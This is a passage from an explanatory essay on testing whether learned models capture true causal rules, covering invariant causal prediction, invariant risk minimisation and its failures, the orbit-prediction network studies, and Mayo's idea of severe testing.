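A false cue that never varies is harder to deal with. When only rainfall changes, the pair X₁ and X₂ passes the test, with a weight of 1/2 on each. The method still doesn't identify the gauge as a cause, but anyone choosing the most accurate passing rule would use both variables, because that cuts the error from 1 to 0.5. If the gauge later became noisier, this rule's error would rise to 1.25. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a false cue can look invariant when the environments don't vary the right things.

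Peters and colleagues tested the method on records of yeast gene activity from 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. When testing whether one gene affected another, they left out the strain without the first gene, then used that strain to check the result. The method named eight pairs that they could check, and six were correct. Random guessing would have been right about 9 per cent of the time, and none of the alternative methods got more than two of its top eight right. The result depended partly on requiring the model to fit the data reasonably well. When the researchers relaxed this requirement, only 9 of 21 pairs were correct.

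Such checks are rarely possible. In another example, Peters and colleagues split 4,739 American school pupils by how far they lived from a four-year college. Researchers can divide ordinary data into environments this way, provided they don't split it by the outcome or its effects. The method suggested that test scores and having a father without a degree affected a pupil's chance of getting a degree, but nobody could run an experiment to check this. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) notes that such conclusions are generally difficult to validate with the data at hand.

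### Training a network to ignore what varies

The method needs a list of variables, but an X-ray is only a grid of pixels. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and co-authors proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which has a network find its own features. The network turns each input x into features φ(x), and a classifier w uses the features to predict the answer. If Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, IRM looks for the φ and w with the smallest total

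Σ Rₑ(w, φ)

on condition that, given φ, no other classifier would do better than w in any of the training environments.

This is hard to compute, so the practical version minimises

Σ [Rₑ(w, φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ with respect to w)²]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The river shows what the penalty does. If a rule uses only the gauge, ordinary training on equal amounts of data from the two original environments settles on a slope of 4/9. Raising it slightly would reduce the error in the first environment and increase it by the same amount in the second, so the two effects cancel. Once squared, they add up instead, and IRM penalises the rule. The rainfall rule has no penalty because a slope of 1 is best in both environments.

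IRM is less strict than the method of Peters and colleagues because it requires the best classifier to stay the same but allows the size of its errors to change. If the noise in the river's level itself varied, rainfall would still have a slope of 1 everywhere and could satisfy IRM, but it would fail the stricter test.

Several proofs suggest that IRM often won't work. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied data in which some features have a fixed relation to the answer and others have a relation that varies between environments. When the input is a linear combination of the features, IRM finds the right rule if there are more environments than varying features. With ten varying features, it needs eleven environments, and images could have far more than ten such features. With fewer environments, IRM relies on features that vary. A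 rule that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the right rule.

The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a rule that scores very close to the best possible under the practical version and behaves almost identically to the right rule in the training environments. In a sufficiently different environment, it gives the same answers as a rule learned by ordinary training in nearly every case. If the relationship between the varying features and the answer is reversed there, its accuracy is almost zero.

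Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of invariant risk minimization (IRM) can miss the intended relation, even on very simple problems like those that motivated IRM. It can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. They also found it extremely sensitive to which sample it was trained on.

Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, accepts in *Against All Likelihood* that the evidence for it is limited, citing proofs and a 2021 comparison of methods that he published with Ishaan Gulrajani. He still thinks that invariance is a better guide to truth than probability, and blames IRM's difficulties partly on how little information a single label gives about the rule behind it. He suggests asking a language model the same question in many contexts, such as from the viewpoints of different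 medical specialists, and keeping what the answers share. He acknowledges that this can't expose errors common to all the model's training text.

Researchers are still testing IRM, for example on text classifiers. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses that IRM depends on false cues varying between training environments while the relations that matter stay the same.

### From predicting orbits to predicting forces

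A test can also change the task. Richens and co-authors proved that an agent that succeeds at enough different goals must have learned an accurate model, which suggests why changing the task might help.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned Newtonian mechanics. Kepler could predict a planet's position by treating its orbit as an ellipse. Newton explained the ellipse by a force between the planet and the sun, proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Good predictions of position can't show whether a network has learned Kepler's ellipse or Newton's law, but asking it about forces might.

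They trained a network with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Then they tested it with what they call an inductive bias probe:

1. Make a small data set in which each answer depends only on the state of the system, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
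2. Train the network further on those examples.
3. Record its predictions for other cases.
4. Repeat with many such data sets, and check whether the network tends to treat two cases alike when their states are alike.

With 100 data sets of 100 examples each, the network did badly. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

The researchers also trained the network to predict forces. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they summarised the network's predictions with a program that searches for formulas. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three left out distance. A simple method was given the true states and predicted each force from the most similar known cases, and its predictions led to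 Newton's law all five times.

Networks trained on the board game Othello seemed to merge situations that their task gave them little reason to distinguish. Their preferred moves were legal more than 99 per cent of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained them to draw the board, they often got pieces wrong but still drew a board with the same legal moves as the real one.

### Objections to the orbit study

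The comparison with the simple method was not quite fair, because that method was given the masses directly. In the main simulations a planet's mass had almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could hardly have inferred the mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly corrected for this by rescaling the forces in each orbit of our solar system so that the planet's mass didn't matter. In the larger experiment, they gave the network two known forces from each test orbit. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

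A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something it can use elsewhere. On Othello, one type of network scored no better on the probe after training on the game than an untrained network of the same design. But when both were trained to identify which player had more pieces on the board, the one that had already trained on Othello was right 96 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent. Across the five types of network, though, higher probe scores tended to go with better performance on new tasks.

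Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins without telling the network which bins were adjacent. The network had to learn this from the data and did so only roughly, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues used the coordinates themselves instead of bins, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up.

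What their networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal activity, but the force less precisely. With only two positions, the reverse was true. The networks given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing the network that predicted best would have favoured Kepler's ellipse over Newton's force.

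These results make it doubtful that networks of this kind can't learn Newtonian mechanics. They don't show that the network with two positions would pass the original test, because being able to read the force from a network doesn't mean that the network uses it. Some of the result may even follow from arithmetic. Over short steps, a planet's acceleration is roughly proportional to

next position − 2 × current position + previous position

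so a network that stores the last two positions and predicts the next one well already has most of what it needs to give the force.

Kepler's ellipses are a real regularity that holds for any planet orbiting a single star undisturbed. If a second star comes close, the ellipses fail but Newton's law still holds. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

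Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 a few forces from each of five solar systems, without saying what the numbers represented. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The test was small, and companies have since replaced those models.

### When success hides a poor model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found a similar gap in agents that control simple simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole. Each agent has a component that predicts the result of each action. The researchers gave this component a recorded series of actions and compared its predictions with what the agent inferred from the images that actually followed. Some agents earned high rewards even though their predictions were poor after a few steps.

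To find out how this was possible, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of one type of agent that had learned directly from rewards, so that it planned using only its predictions. Agents with accurate predictions did as well as before. In two of the three environments, agents that had learned from images did much worse, so the removed parts had been making up for bad predictions that reward alone could not have revealed.

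### Whether the test could have failed

The philosopher Deborah Mayo generalizes this concern in *Severe Testing* (2019), arguing that a claim hasn't passed a severe test if people have done little or nothing that would have refuted it. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) restates her requirement that data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that probably would have exposed a flaw if there were one. Agreement with the data isn't enough, which is why students in Wason's task learned so little from the triples they tried.

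A severe test needs both the right change in conditions and enough data. Suppose a researcher tests, at the 5 per cent level, the claim that the river gauge's slope is the same everywhere. If she compares two samples from the first environment, the test will reject the claim only 5 per cent of the time, however large the samples, so passing it doesn't support the claim. If she compares 20 observations from each environment, she has about an even chance of finding that the claim is false. With 100 from each, the chance is over 99 per cent.

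A failed test needs similar scrutiny. The orbit network's failure counts against it only if a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics would probably have passed. The simple method's success shows that the force task was possible for a learner that knew the state. Networks also scored well on the probe in an easier problem, tracking a position on a short line. A more direct check would have been to run the probe on an orbit network already known to represent forces, but Vafa and colleagues did not do this.

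Severity is harder to use as a precise measure. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that severity does not converge as samples grow unless the threshold for passing depends on the sample size. Severity also depends on which errors the researcher considers. The comparison with 100 observations severely tests for a change in slope, but it does not test whether the gauge will freeze in winter. Someone can always invent a rival hypothesis that agrees with every test so far, but this is true for any hypothesis, so it is no reason to doubt a particular one.

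### Choosing a test without knowing the answer

Vafa and colleagues could test for Newton's law because they already knew it. Their probe needs a candidate rule to compare the network with, which they list as a limitation. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, one of the researchers says that if a system succeeds on problems where people know the truth, there is more reason to trust it on problems where they don't. That holds only if the two kinds of problem are alike, and a researcher may not know whether they are.

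She can also look for rival rules that fit her data equally well and choose a test on which they disagree. For the river, she can make a table of which tests each rule would pass or fail, without knowing which row is true. A noisier gauge would separate the rainfall rule from the rule that uses both variables, and more variable rainfall would separate it from the rule that uses neither. Trained networks are too complicated for such a table, but she could train several and look for unusual cases on which they disagree.

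This works only for rivals she has thought of or happened to train. Researchers corrected the simulated search for new materials, but they already knew which region it had overlooked. A learner without such knowledge will often find it more useful to change many things at once than to repeat familiar conditions, as long as the changes don't act directly on the outcome.

She also has to decide which changes a rule should hold under, since few rules hold under all of them. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who wrote that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments in social science. Nozick proposed in his 2001 book *Invariances* that scientists work out the facts and the relevant changes together, revising each in light of the other. For example, a doctor might find that a drug works in every hospital except one. She could give up the claim that it works, or look for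 what differs at that hospital. If its patients tend to lack an enzyme that the drug needs, a rule that includes the enzyme may hold in all the hospitals. She can test that rule by comparing patients with and without the enzyme in each hospital.
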